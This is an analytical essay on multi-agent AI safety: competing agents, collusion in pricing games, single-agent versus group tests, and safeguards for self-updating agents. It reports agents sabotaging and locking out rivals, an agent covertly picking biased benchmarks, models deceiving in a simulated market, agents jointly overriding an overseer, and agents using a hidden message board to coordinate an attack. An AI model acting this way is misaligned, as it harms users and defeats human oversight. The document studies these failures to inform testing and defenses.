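Any attack by the evolved programs stayed inside a game. Anthropic's three agents from the hard cases worked on an ordinary computer system. They had orders to rewrite the same Python program in different languages, and at first they didn't know about one another. All three were copies of the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the program. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

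An agent in this position would see its finished work repeatedly replaced by someone else's. Agents running every model tested quickly decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the rest, and the sabotage grew more aggressive as the others responded. Agents shut one another out of the shared machine, left software running that kept interrupting their rivals' work, and passed off harmful code as another agent's. Some had an idea of the damage they could do. An agent running Mythos Preview, considering whether to revoke the others' access, weighed the harm this could do to real colleagues against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

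In some of the conflicts, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. Some were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most were won by force or left unsettled.

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and in some episodes a Mythos 5 agent gave back a victory it had already won by force. Anthropic concludes that the more capable models were not simply better behaved, since they could also take forceful action faster.

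Many of the truces were sensible. The agents removed their harmful code, left written apologies, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly". In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language made the program run best. One of these contests was somewhat underhand. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

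### How far the orders explain the conflict

The orders guaranteed some kind of conflict. Only one version could replace the program, so at least two agents had to fail or give way. The experimenters also gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, and didn't tell them that anyone else was working on it. A human programmer whose work kept vanishing might also suspect sabotage.

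But the orders don't explain the agents' methods, since any agent could have stopped to ask. Models with the same orders and powers also behaved very differently, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the models themselves contributed. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they kept failing to consider what the other agents might be trying to do. It also points to a tension in building agents that should overcome obstacles without help but also know when to stop and defer to a person.

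It is unclear how much of the fighting came from the conflicting orders and how much from the agents' ignorance of one another, because Anthropic reports no comparison with compatible orders and none in which the agents knew about one another from the start. The truces came when agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions, so one sentence telling them this at the start might have prevented much of the fighting. Mixing different models would also help, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices and may all have concluded too quickly that the others were hostile. The setting is plausible, since Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use, and two departments of a company could easily give their agents conflicting orders.

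The agents adapted to one another within an episode, but every episode began with the same weights and the same orders, so the escalation was not drift across updates. If the agents had kept notes between episodes, they might have learned either to lock rivals out early or to look for conflicting orders before fighting. Which they learned would depend heavily on the feedback. If each agent were scored only on whether it completed its migration, a successful lockout would count as a win, and a truce would count as a failure for at least two of the three agents.

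## What tests of a single agent can and cannot predict

If Anthropic had run each of its three migration agents alone, each would probably have just rewritten a Python program in another language. The sabotage began when the agents got in one another's way. Most safety tests of language models are single-agent evaluations, which examine one agent, usually in a fixed state, with no other adapting agents present. The case against relying on such tests for self-evolving agents in competition has four premises.

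Premise 1: An agent's best strategy depends on what its rivals do.

Premise 2: The agent that a tester examines is not the agent that exists after many updates.

Premise 3: A group made up of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

Premise 4: Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

Conclusion: A good result in a single-agent test doesn't establish that the agent will behave well among adapting rivals.

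The conclusion is fairly modest, since a test can fall short of proof and still predict a great deal. To see where a prediction might go wrong, let h(π, ρ) be the rate of harmful conduct by an agent with strategy π among rivals with strategies ρ. A test before release measures h(π_0, ρ_0), where ρ_0 stands for whatever rivals the tester supplies, often none. After k updates, the agent's customers face h(π_k, ρ_k). The error in the prediction is then

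h(π_k, ρ_k) − h(π_0, ρ_0) = [h(π_0, ρ_k) − h(π_0, ρ_0)] + [h(π_k, ρ_k) − h(π_0, ρ_k)]

The first bracket is the effect of meeting different rivals, and the second is the effect of the agent's own updates. These effects may add up or cancel out. Harms that require several agents, such as a cartel, need a separate calculation because h describes only one agent.

### Rivals change what pays

In game theory, the best strategy depends on the opponents, and the conduct of real agents does too. In the pricing experiments of Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents colluded. When a patient agent faced a fixed program instead, prices stayed close to the competitive level, so a test using only that program would have missed the collusion.

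But agents often don't play their best strategy, so their conduct may vary less than the theory suggests. GPT-5.5 rejected every cartel that Fable 5 proposed, although joining might have been profitable. A firm habit, good or bad, should appear against almost any opponent.

A tester can also supply the opponents. Anthropic had one agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about surroundings it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of the scene, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but it would eventually receive a false report that contradicted an honest one. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. This kind of test helps a developer predict how a model would cope with dishonest rivals, but unlike a self-evolving rival,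 a scripted scout can't learn which lies work.

### The agent after its updates

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of the final version of the model unless it states otherwise. If a customer then adds instructions, a memory and a way of revising both, the result is an agent that the developer never saw. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises a similar problem for plans to ensure a model is aligned when training ends, since misalignment may arise well into deployment.

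An agent's behavior can change a lot as it evolves. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Agents can also inherit harmful goals. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with ordinary instructions sometimes carried out such goals after earlier agents had left them in notes.

In other cases an update changes very little. After one revision in the Bidding Arena, only slightly more sessions contained a falsehood, so a test before the update would have closely predicted the rate after it. No experiment described so far has tracked a competing agent's honesty over dozens of revisions, so it is unknown whether such a test would still be accurate after that many.

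A tester could also try to measure the risk of drift in advance. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* proposes checking whether a model that passes the standard safety tests will continue misaligned behaviour that it inherits from other models or files. This check needs only one agent, but the tester has to guess what it is likely to inherit.

### Eight agents and a threshold of four

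In one version of the collusion game run by Han and colleagues, collusion succeeded if at least four of the eight agents joined. Suppose that a tester finds that one agent colludes with probability p, and that eight such agents choose independently. The chance that collusion succeeds is

P = Σ C(8, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(8 − k), summed from k = 4 to k = 8,

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of eight. The table applies this formula to the first-round rates from the game and to an imaginary, better-behaved agent.

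| Agents | One agent colludes | Average colluders per group | Groups in which collusion succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | 10% | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| After GRPO | 36% | 2.9 | 31% |
| After DPO | 57% | 4.6 | 78% |
| No extra training | 77% | 6.1 | 98% |

A group can be safer than its members if each agent rarely colludes. When each agent colludes only 10% of the time, four of them will hardly ever do so together. But above an individual rate of about 40%, groups succeed at colluding more often than a single agent attempts it. The GRPO-trained agents are just below that rate. A tester might call one of them mostly safe because it declined in nearly two-thirds of cases, yet almost a third of the groups would succeed at the first attempt.

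The gap can widen once the agents see the result. Suppose that each agent's rate of collusion rises from 36% to 57% after a success and falls to 10% after a failure. The 31% of groups that succeeded will then succeed again 78% of the time, while the others will almost never succeed. The average rate across all groups falls to about 25%, so the agents seem to be improving even though collusion is becoming established in nearly a third of the groups. A single agent tested with an empty record would still collude 36% of the time, which is too low for the groups that succeeded and too high for the others.

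These rates of change are invented. In the actual game, the average rose from round to round at this threshold, so the agents must have reacted more to success, or less to failure, than in the example.

### Organisations of agents

The calculation above treats agents as separate until they see one another's results. Agents that work together can also affect what each one pays attention to. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents in different roles on the same jobs. Ten of the jobs were consulting projects, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommender, for which false stories attracted more views, and the other was a program that chose which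 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved more of the business goals than single agents did, but behaved worse. Shen and colleagues used an automatic grader to score the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed the published constitution Anthropic trains its models on. Teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that did the job. Human raters also preferred the single agents' proposals on ethical grounds, but by a smaller margin than the automatic grader did.

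The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. When agents did raise concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. In the accounting-software firm, one agent might look up installation times while another wrote the offer, and the warning about old records could easily get lost between them.

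A better model removed most of the difference in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, working in a team made the agents' behavior less ethical by the following amounts.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news project, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team. A single-agent test would have predicted this improvement but missed the gap between behavior alone and in a team, which hadn't changed. Shen and colleagues found no such gap in most cases for two GPT models, but this is weak evidence that those models are safe in teams, because GPT-4.1 already scored low alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

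The agents in these teams shared a goal, so a group can behave worse than its members even without rivalry. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a real incident from 2026, also outside competition, in which OpenAI agents in separate test runs used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Groups can also fail at tasks that their members can do alone. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice. One agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

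### Agents that accept correction

A corrigible agent lets a human approve, change or stop what it does. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still override their overseer when they act together. In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a human manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without asking, wait for the manager's decision or scrap the campaign. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. If a lone campaign would earn u, the manager approves it with probability

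e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as launching or scrapping. If its estimate of the profit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An agent that is nearly certain of the outcome has little to gain from asking someone fallible.

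With σ and β both set to 1, the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, so each would wait if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1 first, and omits scrapping, which is never the best reply.

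| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, the manager might approve only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 therefore does slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39). Once agent 1 has launched, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 instead of 0.03), and neither gains by going back to waiting. Both agents override the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

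The result doesn't depend on each agent being so close to the limit of 0.5, though that does make the numbers look contrived. If each agent expects a profit of m from its own campaign and a loss of m from the other's, then under the formulas of Agrawal and colleagues, joint override is an equilibrium for any m above 0.3, although waiting for approval may be one too.

The problem disappears when the joint profit is the sum of the two agents' profits. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever this agent does, so it can't change this agent's decision. The proof extends to any number of agents. Even a small departure from a sum can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will stop waiting once the other has launched, because its campaign would then add 0.55, which is over the limit.

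Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. In the example, the two agents disagree about the same facts, so exchanging forecasts might solve the problem. The result also depends on the manager being fallible. If the agents expected the manager always to pick the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The proof shows that agents that behave well alone may not behave well together, but it didn't involve language models, so it doesn't show how often actual agents would fail.

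### Copies of one model

Anthropic has seen copies of a model make very similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When another group was told to make something impressive, more than half wrote either a program for rendering realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself, though they could have discussed how to divide the work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which lowered their rewards.

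The eight-agent table assumes that agents choose independently. If they tend to make similar choices, its predictions can be wrong, and the error matters most where an agent looks safest. Suppose that each agent colludes with a probability of 50% in one situation out of five and never in the other four. A tester who averages over situations will still report 10%. But collusion will succeed in 64% of the groups that face the tempting situation, or about 13% of all groups, instead of the 0.5% expected if agents choose independently. At high rates, similarity can make collusion less likely to succeed. If all eight DPO-trained agents always made the same choice, collusion would succeed in 57% of groups instead of 78%.

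Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run the same model. Similarity can also help outsiders, as when every member of a cartel cuts its price at once. And it makes testing easier, because what a tester learns about one copy probably applies to the rest. To use that advantage, the tester has to report results for each situation as well as the average.

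### Opus 5 in the audit and in the Arena

Claude Opus 5 behaved well in a broad single-agent test and badly in competition. In its system card, Anthropic calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reports that it also had the fewest deceptive outputs of any Anthropic model. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, the same model invented supplier quotes, broke price truces and ignored requests for refunds. TechRepublic adds that it recognised price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and dividing products among the sellers.

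According to the reference page *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic audits each model in about 2,300 sessions, based on some 1,150 written scenarios. One model simulates the users and the results of the tested model's tool calls, and it can rewind a conversation to try something else. Another model scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions.

These results are compatible because the audit compares a model with its predecessors over many situations, so a model can come first and still behave badly in one of them. An Arena run is also far longer than a typical conversation, and its instructions put profit above almost everything else. According to the reference page *Andon Labs*, the instructions in the Mythos Preview runs also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Any of these differences could explain Opus 5's conduct without any influence from its rivals, and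 Opus 5 also deceived suppliers when it ran the only machine in the simulation.

Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8 in the audit, but Andon Labs found plenty of deception by Opus 5 in its simulations and none by Opus 4.8. Anyone relying on the audit would have picked the wrong model as the more honest competitor. The audit isn't always wrong, though, since Opus 4.8 had improved on Opus 4.7 both in Anthropic's other honesty tests and in the Arena. Two comparisons are too few to show how well the audit predicts competitive conduct in general.

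The latest model doesn't always score best, either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the same audit. It would be interesting to know whether Mythos 5.1 also did worse in the Arena.

### What single-agent tests can predict

Some of the worst conduct described so far was present before any agent had updated. A static test that gave a single bidder a private profile, a demanding client and a reason to exaggerate would have revealed most of the lying in the Bidding Arena. A developer who skipped such a test because agents change later would miss an existing problem.

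A better-designed test of one agent can also reveal a good deal about a group. In the eight-agent game, a tester could show a single agent invented records in which from zero to eight agents colluded in the previous round. Let r(k) be the rate at which the agent colludes after seeing k colluders. If the agents choose independently, the number of colluders in the next round follows the same formula as before, with r(k) in place of p. Measuring these nine rates would be enough to estimate whether collusion spreads or dies out, at least if the agents pay attention only to the last round. The method becomes impractical when agents exchange free text or remember long histories, because the tester can't try every record.

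It may also be easier than feared to stop harmful ideas from spreading between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to find instructions that make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on. They gave these instructions to one of six agents on a coding project and checked what the others had written in their memory files by the end. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A love of whales spread more widely. In longer chains of brief meetings, the ideas often became milder as agents retold them. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited.

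Differences this large between models suggest that a tester could learn much about how the message spreads by showing it to one agent and checking whether that agent passes it on. But the ideas in this experiment brought the agents no reward, whereas each sale would reinforce a sales trick that wins orders. A warning about contagious ideologies might also not help much against such a trick, because the trick would look like ordinary business advice.

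Two other studies are less reassuring. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues) reports that models became more antisocial after playing social-dilemma games in conversation, especially with malicious partners, and that reinforcing their instructions was not enough to prevent this. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of how opinions spread, conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. How easily such effects can be mitigated therefore seems to depend on what is spreading and how.

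### The multi-agent tests that developers publish

Developers publish few tests of how their models treat other agents. Anthropic's process for assessing catastrophic risks begins with the capabilities of individual models. The Opus 5 system card has a section on multiple agents, with team versions of a web-research test and a programming test, but it is in the capabilities chapter. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that, apart from these basic tests, the Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card.

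Capability tests are still relevant to safety, because a group may be able to do things that its members can't. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. In the parts of the code that both had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient, but they found only 12 of the same flaws. Testing the agents separately would have roughly predicted how productive the group was, but not which flaws it would find.

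Anthropic published that experiment, along with the scripted scouts and the turf war, in a research article rather than in its models' system cards. The Arena remains the closest thing to a regular release test of agents that adapt while they compete, although the agents' notes are not known to carry over from one simulated year to the next.

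## Safeguards for agents that change after release

Tests before release can't cover every version of an agent that later updates will produce, so some safeguards have to act after release. The accounting-software firm could have tried to keep its agent honest by preventing it from editing its rules on delivery dates, testing π_2 before adopting it, retraining the model on truthful offers, or withholding part of the reward until the software was running. If these measures failed, customers could still have sued.

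### Limits on what an agent may rewrite

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends specifying which components a system may change and who may authorise changes to those limits. The sales agent might then be free to revise its technique but able only to read its rules on honesty.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows why such rules need protection even when an agent seems safe without them. The agent in the study kept login details for several users, and four overlapping safeguards prohibited it from using one person's details for another. In each round, a program proposed deleting one safeguard, and an acceptance gate compared the old and new versions of the agent on a batch of tasks. While one good safeguard remained, deleting another had almost no effect that the gate could measure. In one case, a gate that checked every risky task in its batch accepted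 three deletions in a row. The resulting agent misused login details in only 2.5% of runs, but the rate was 57.5% when the weaker model Qwen3-30B was given the same instructions.

Making the safety text read-only prevented this loss, but it can reduce performance. In a second setting, where agents cleaned up a simulated computer system in very few steps, the full set of safeguards cut the main model's success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 30%. Read-only rules also don't restrict changes to the rest of the prompt. In three runs, the prompt-revising program GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, yet two of the three final agents misused login details when run on a weaker model.

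### Review before an update takes effect

The simplest gate accepts any version that solves more tasks than the previous one. With this gate, five of six runs in the login experiment ended with an unprotected agent, but none did when the gate required a statistically significant improvement.

Significance filters out lucky deletions, but some deletions really do improve performance. Suppose that removing a safeguard raises the success rate by g, that the gate tests n tasks, and that σ is the standard deviation of the difference per task. Under the approximation that So and colleagues use, the chance of accepting the deletion is

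P ≈ Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If g is 0.15 and σ is 0.5, this chance is 38% with 20 tasks, 60% with 40 and 95% with 120. The experiment showed the same effect more sharply. When a safeguard cost 15 percentage points of success, all six agents stayed protected with 20-task batches, and all six lost their protection with 40-task batches. A developer who enlarges the test to be careful may therefore make things worse. One remedy is to remove each remaining safeguard in turn and check that the agent is still safe, which took 30 extra runs per safeguard.

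A gate can also check how the agent reached its score. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Two programs get there in the same number of moves and earn the same score, but only one leaves the sushi alone. A gate that checks only the number of moves and the score cannot distinguish them. DoppelVet searches for an alternative update with the same score but visibly different behaviour, runs both updates from the same starting point, and asks a language model whether the proposed update is the riskier one. The model judges the pair twice, once in each order, because the order can affect its answer.

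Duan and colleagues followed 464 small programs through ten rounds of self-updating. Without the new check, 141 (30.39%) became less safe at some point. With it, only 2 (0.43%) did, and the check still accepted 89.58% of the safe updates. The results were much weaker for customer-service agents that saved notes in ordinary language, where a computer can't list every alternative as it can for a tiny program. Their rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

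The method runs each alternative in each test situation, so ten alternatives in 20 situations require about 200 runs for each update. It also needs situations that it can replay, and a live rival won't return to its earlier state. Perhaps the most serious problem is that the method only compares alternatives with each other, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. If two sales pitches both promise an impossible date, the method may prefer the milder one even though it is still dishonest.

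Some checks act earlier, when an agent turns something it has read into a saved skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a warning given at that point. Across six models, it cut the attack success rate from 20.3–41.8% to at most 1.8%. It also made the agents less likely to copy harmless code, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore an earlier version. Shao and colleagues recommend an unalterable log of every self-modification and a tested rollback procedure. However, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to reverse. Restoring π_0 would not release a customer who had already signed because of the four-week promise. The paper therefore recommends spending limits and expiring permissions to restrict the damage an agent can do before anyone notices.

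### Repairing an agent that has drifted

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs on agents that had already become less safe. They retrained the self-trained model on 1,000 examples of safe answers. They told the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. In the workflow experiment, one step chose among several attempts, and they instructed it not to choose unsafe ones.

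| Part that changed | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The two prompts each recovered about a quarter of the refusals that the agents had lost. The agent solved 60% of 50 software problems with or without the memory prompt. That prompt also reduced the share of cases in which agents followed a misleading record of past success, from 71.8% to 51.4%, but the same models never made that mistake when they had no memory. Deleting the memory would therefore be more reliable, but the agent would lose what it had learned, which had raised its score on those software problems from 46% to 60%.

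A warning worked better against malicious code from outside. Prompting Qwen3-235B to assess the code's safety raised its refusal rate on dangerous samples from 7.28% to 69.0%. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning every tool an agent makes and having a second model recheck it before reuse, but they didn't test this.

These prompts rely on someone knowing where the danger is. The researchers added the workflow warning to a step they had already identified as the cause, and they admit that such a step would be hard to predict before the workflow evolves. A general appeal to good conduct doesn't require that prediction but may achieve less. In the Bidding Arena, honesty-guided reflection reduced the share of deceptive turns but not the number of false claims.

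### Training against the unwanted conduct

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to make GPT-4o a better competitor by training it to follow specified preferences. They trained it on 400 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using answers derived from economic theory. One version was trained to consider only its own payoff. The "moral" version was trained to consider also what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Two copies of each version then set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47.

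Under P1, the prompt that discourages undermining profitability, untrained agents charged 1.84 on average, self-interested agents 1.73 and moral agents 1.64. The moral training removed a little over half of the markup. Under the more competitive prompt, P2, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44. Each condition had only three runs, so these figures are rough at best.

It is also unclear why the moral training worked. In the usual version of the theory, an agent that chooses x against an opponent that chooses y maximises

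(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where π is its payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the moral question. If "everyone" means the two sellers, π(x, x) is highest at the monopoly price. A moral seller should therefore charge more than a selfish one, because cooperating with a rival in this market means colluding against the customers. Lu and colleagues found the opposite. They consider the low prices consistent with the theory, but the model may have learned something vaguer, such as a liking for fairness, and it is hard to predict how that would carry over to another market.

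Alignment training also has to keep working as an agent learns from later experience. In Han and colleagues' threshold game, collusion rose again after alignment training whenever early attempts succeeded. A developer can instead leave out the training that causes harmful behavior. Anthropic did this when it left business training out of Opus 4.8, though the model then negotiated worse deals.

Anderson objects more generally to training against misconduct. Suppose a developer adds a second model that penalises visible lying or collusion. If such conduct still earns a high reward when undetected, training favours subtler forms of it, and agents may even learn to collude in hiding it. Using the second model only for monitoring, with no effect on the reward, removes the direct pressure to hide misconduct, but Anderson thinks some pressure could remain. This is a prediction about future training,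 not an experimental result, though it fits the behaviour of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents gamed a check more often when they could see how it worked.

### Written principles and enforced rules

A market operator may be unable to retrain the agents trading in its market, but it can change how profitable their behavior is. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared enforced rules with written ones in a simulated market where two sellers decide how much to produce of two products. Each seller has a cost advantage in one product, and the two can collude by dividing the market so that each makes only that product. The sellers are agents that keep plans and insights from round to round.

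In one condition, the agents had no rules. In another, their prompt contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public figures in every round for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product. A second program then issued warnings, fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. Sellers could reduce their fines by competing again, and they received a notice of their current standing in each round. The researchers ran each condition 90 times with six combinations of models, and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

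| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written rules | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written rules made little difference overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini sellers the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations.

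Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction, and π_C and π_N are the profits from colluding and competing. With the demand and costs of the earlier study on which they based their market, each seller earns about 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 by dividing the market. The temptation is therefore 356 per round. A 35% fine costs a colluding seller 630, so it deters only if it follows at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine needs to follow only 26% of the time.

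The sellers still broke rules often enough that the programs intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Part of the fall in profit may therefore come from fines rather than lower prices for customers. Enforcement also gave the agents regular feedback, which the written rules didn't. Testing notices without fines would show how much that feedback contributed.

A bigger concern is that the collusion score is based on how far each product's output is concentrated in one seller and how far each seller specialises, both of which the program also polices. Two sellers could each produce half the monopoly quantity of both products, charge customers the full monopoly price and score zero. The program might still detect this collusion, because it also checks for output levels that stay too similar, but the score would miss it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues themselves warn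 that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

### Penalties and new competitors in a pricing market

Garra tested three safeguards in the two-seller pricing market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs per condition. The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The second was a hidden penalty. The third was a new seller that charged random prices close to the competitive level.

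The penalty reduced each seller's profit π to

π − φX,

where φ is the probability of detection and X the seller's accumulated overcharges, which fade by a tenth each period. The probability rises when prices have been well above the competitive level over the previous 25 periods. At the price that unregulated sellers charged under P1, a lasting overcharge would cost them about 17% of their profit, and at the monopoly price nearly half. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the rule.

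| Safeguard | Average price, P1 | Share of the way from competitive to monopoly price, P1 | The same share, P2 | P1 runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | −17% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | −4% | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 8% | −9% | 3 of 7 |
| New seller | 1.33 | −37% | −57% | 0 of 7 |

The warning helped more than the written rules in *Institutional AI* did, but most sellers still overcharged under P1. There is little sign that the warning also taught sellers to hide their reasoning. Garra reports 503 sentences about price wars in the sellers' plans after the warning, compared with 1,610 without it, but the larger total appears to come from three times as many runs. Per run, the figures are about 36 and 38.

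The penalty nearly eliminated the markup, but a real regulator would find it hard to copy. To calculate overcharges, the regulator has to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that firms don't publish. The simulated sellers also incurred the penalty in every period. A real fine usually arrives years after the conduct, so an agent that learns from recent results might never learn that the conduct led to the fine.

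The new seller had the largest effect, partly because a third product brings ordinary competition. That row of the table therefore uses a lower competitive price, 1.39. But a regulator can't easily create a competitor, and a real competitor might learn to collude, as three patient sellers did in the markets of Keppo and colleagues. Garra's new seller couldn't join a cartel because it chose its prices at random.

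### Private channels and reputation

Removing private messages makes explicit agreements harder, but agents can still watch and match one another's public prices, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. Agents may also build a new channel. Anderson reports that OpenAI unknowingly cleared a hidden message board its agents were using to attack Hugging Face, and that the agents eventually set it up again. Closing channels can also prevent useful agreements, since the agents in Anthropic's migration conflict needed some way to communicate before they could agree on a truce.

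Reputation can help only if customers find out whether an agent's claims were true. A firm that publishes its actual installation times gives the sales agent a reason to quote honest times. The evidence so far is mixed. In Bhandary and colleagues' shared-biosphere game, letting agents remember who had kept their word reduced betrayals but hardly affected false announcements overall. Among sellers, a reputation for reliability could do harm, because a cartel is more stable when its members trust one another.

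### Competition law and pricing algorithms

Cartel law depends on proof of an agreement. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, both the main federal provision and California's Cartwright Act of 1907 prohibit agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Two sellers may each raise prices in response to the other without having agreed to anything. The law has reason to tolerate this, because a court can order firms to stop discussing prices but can hardly order them to ignore what their rivals charge. Anthropic's pricing agents, which negotiated minimum prices in messages, would leave the kind of evidence courts look for, while the agents of Fish and colleagues would not.

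California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms". According to JD Supra's *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms*, these are any methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing one is illegal if it forms part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade. The law also creates liability for anyone who coerces others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

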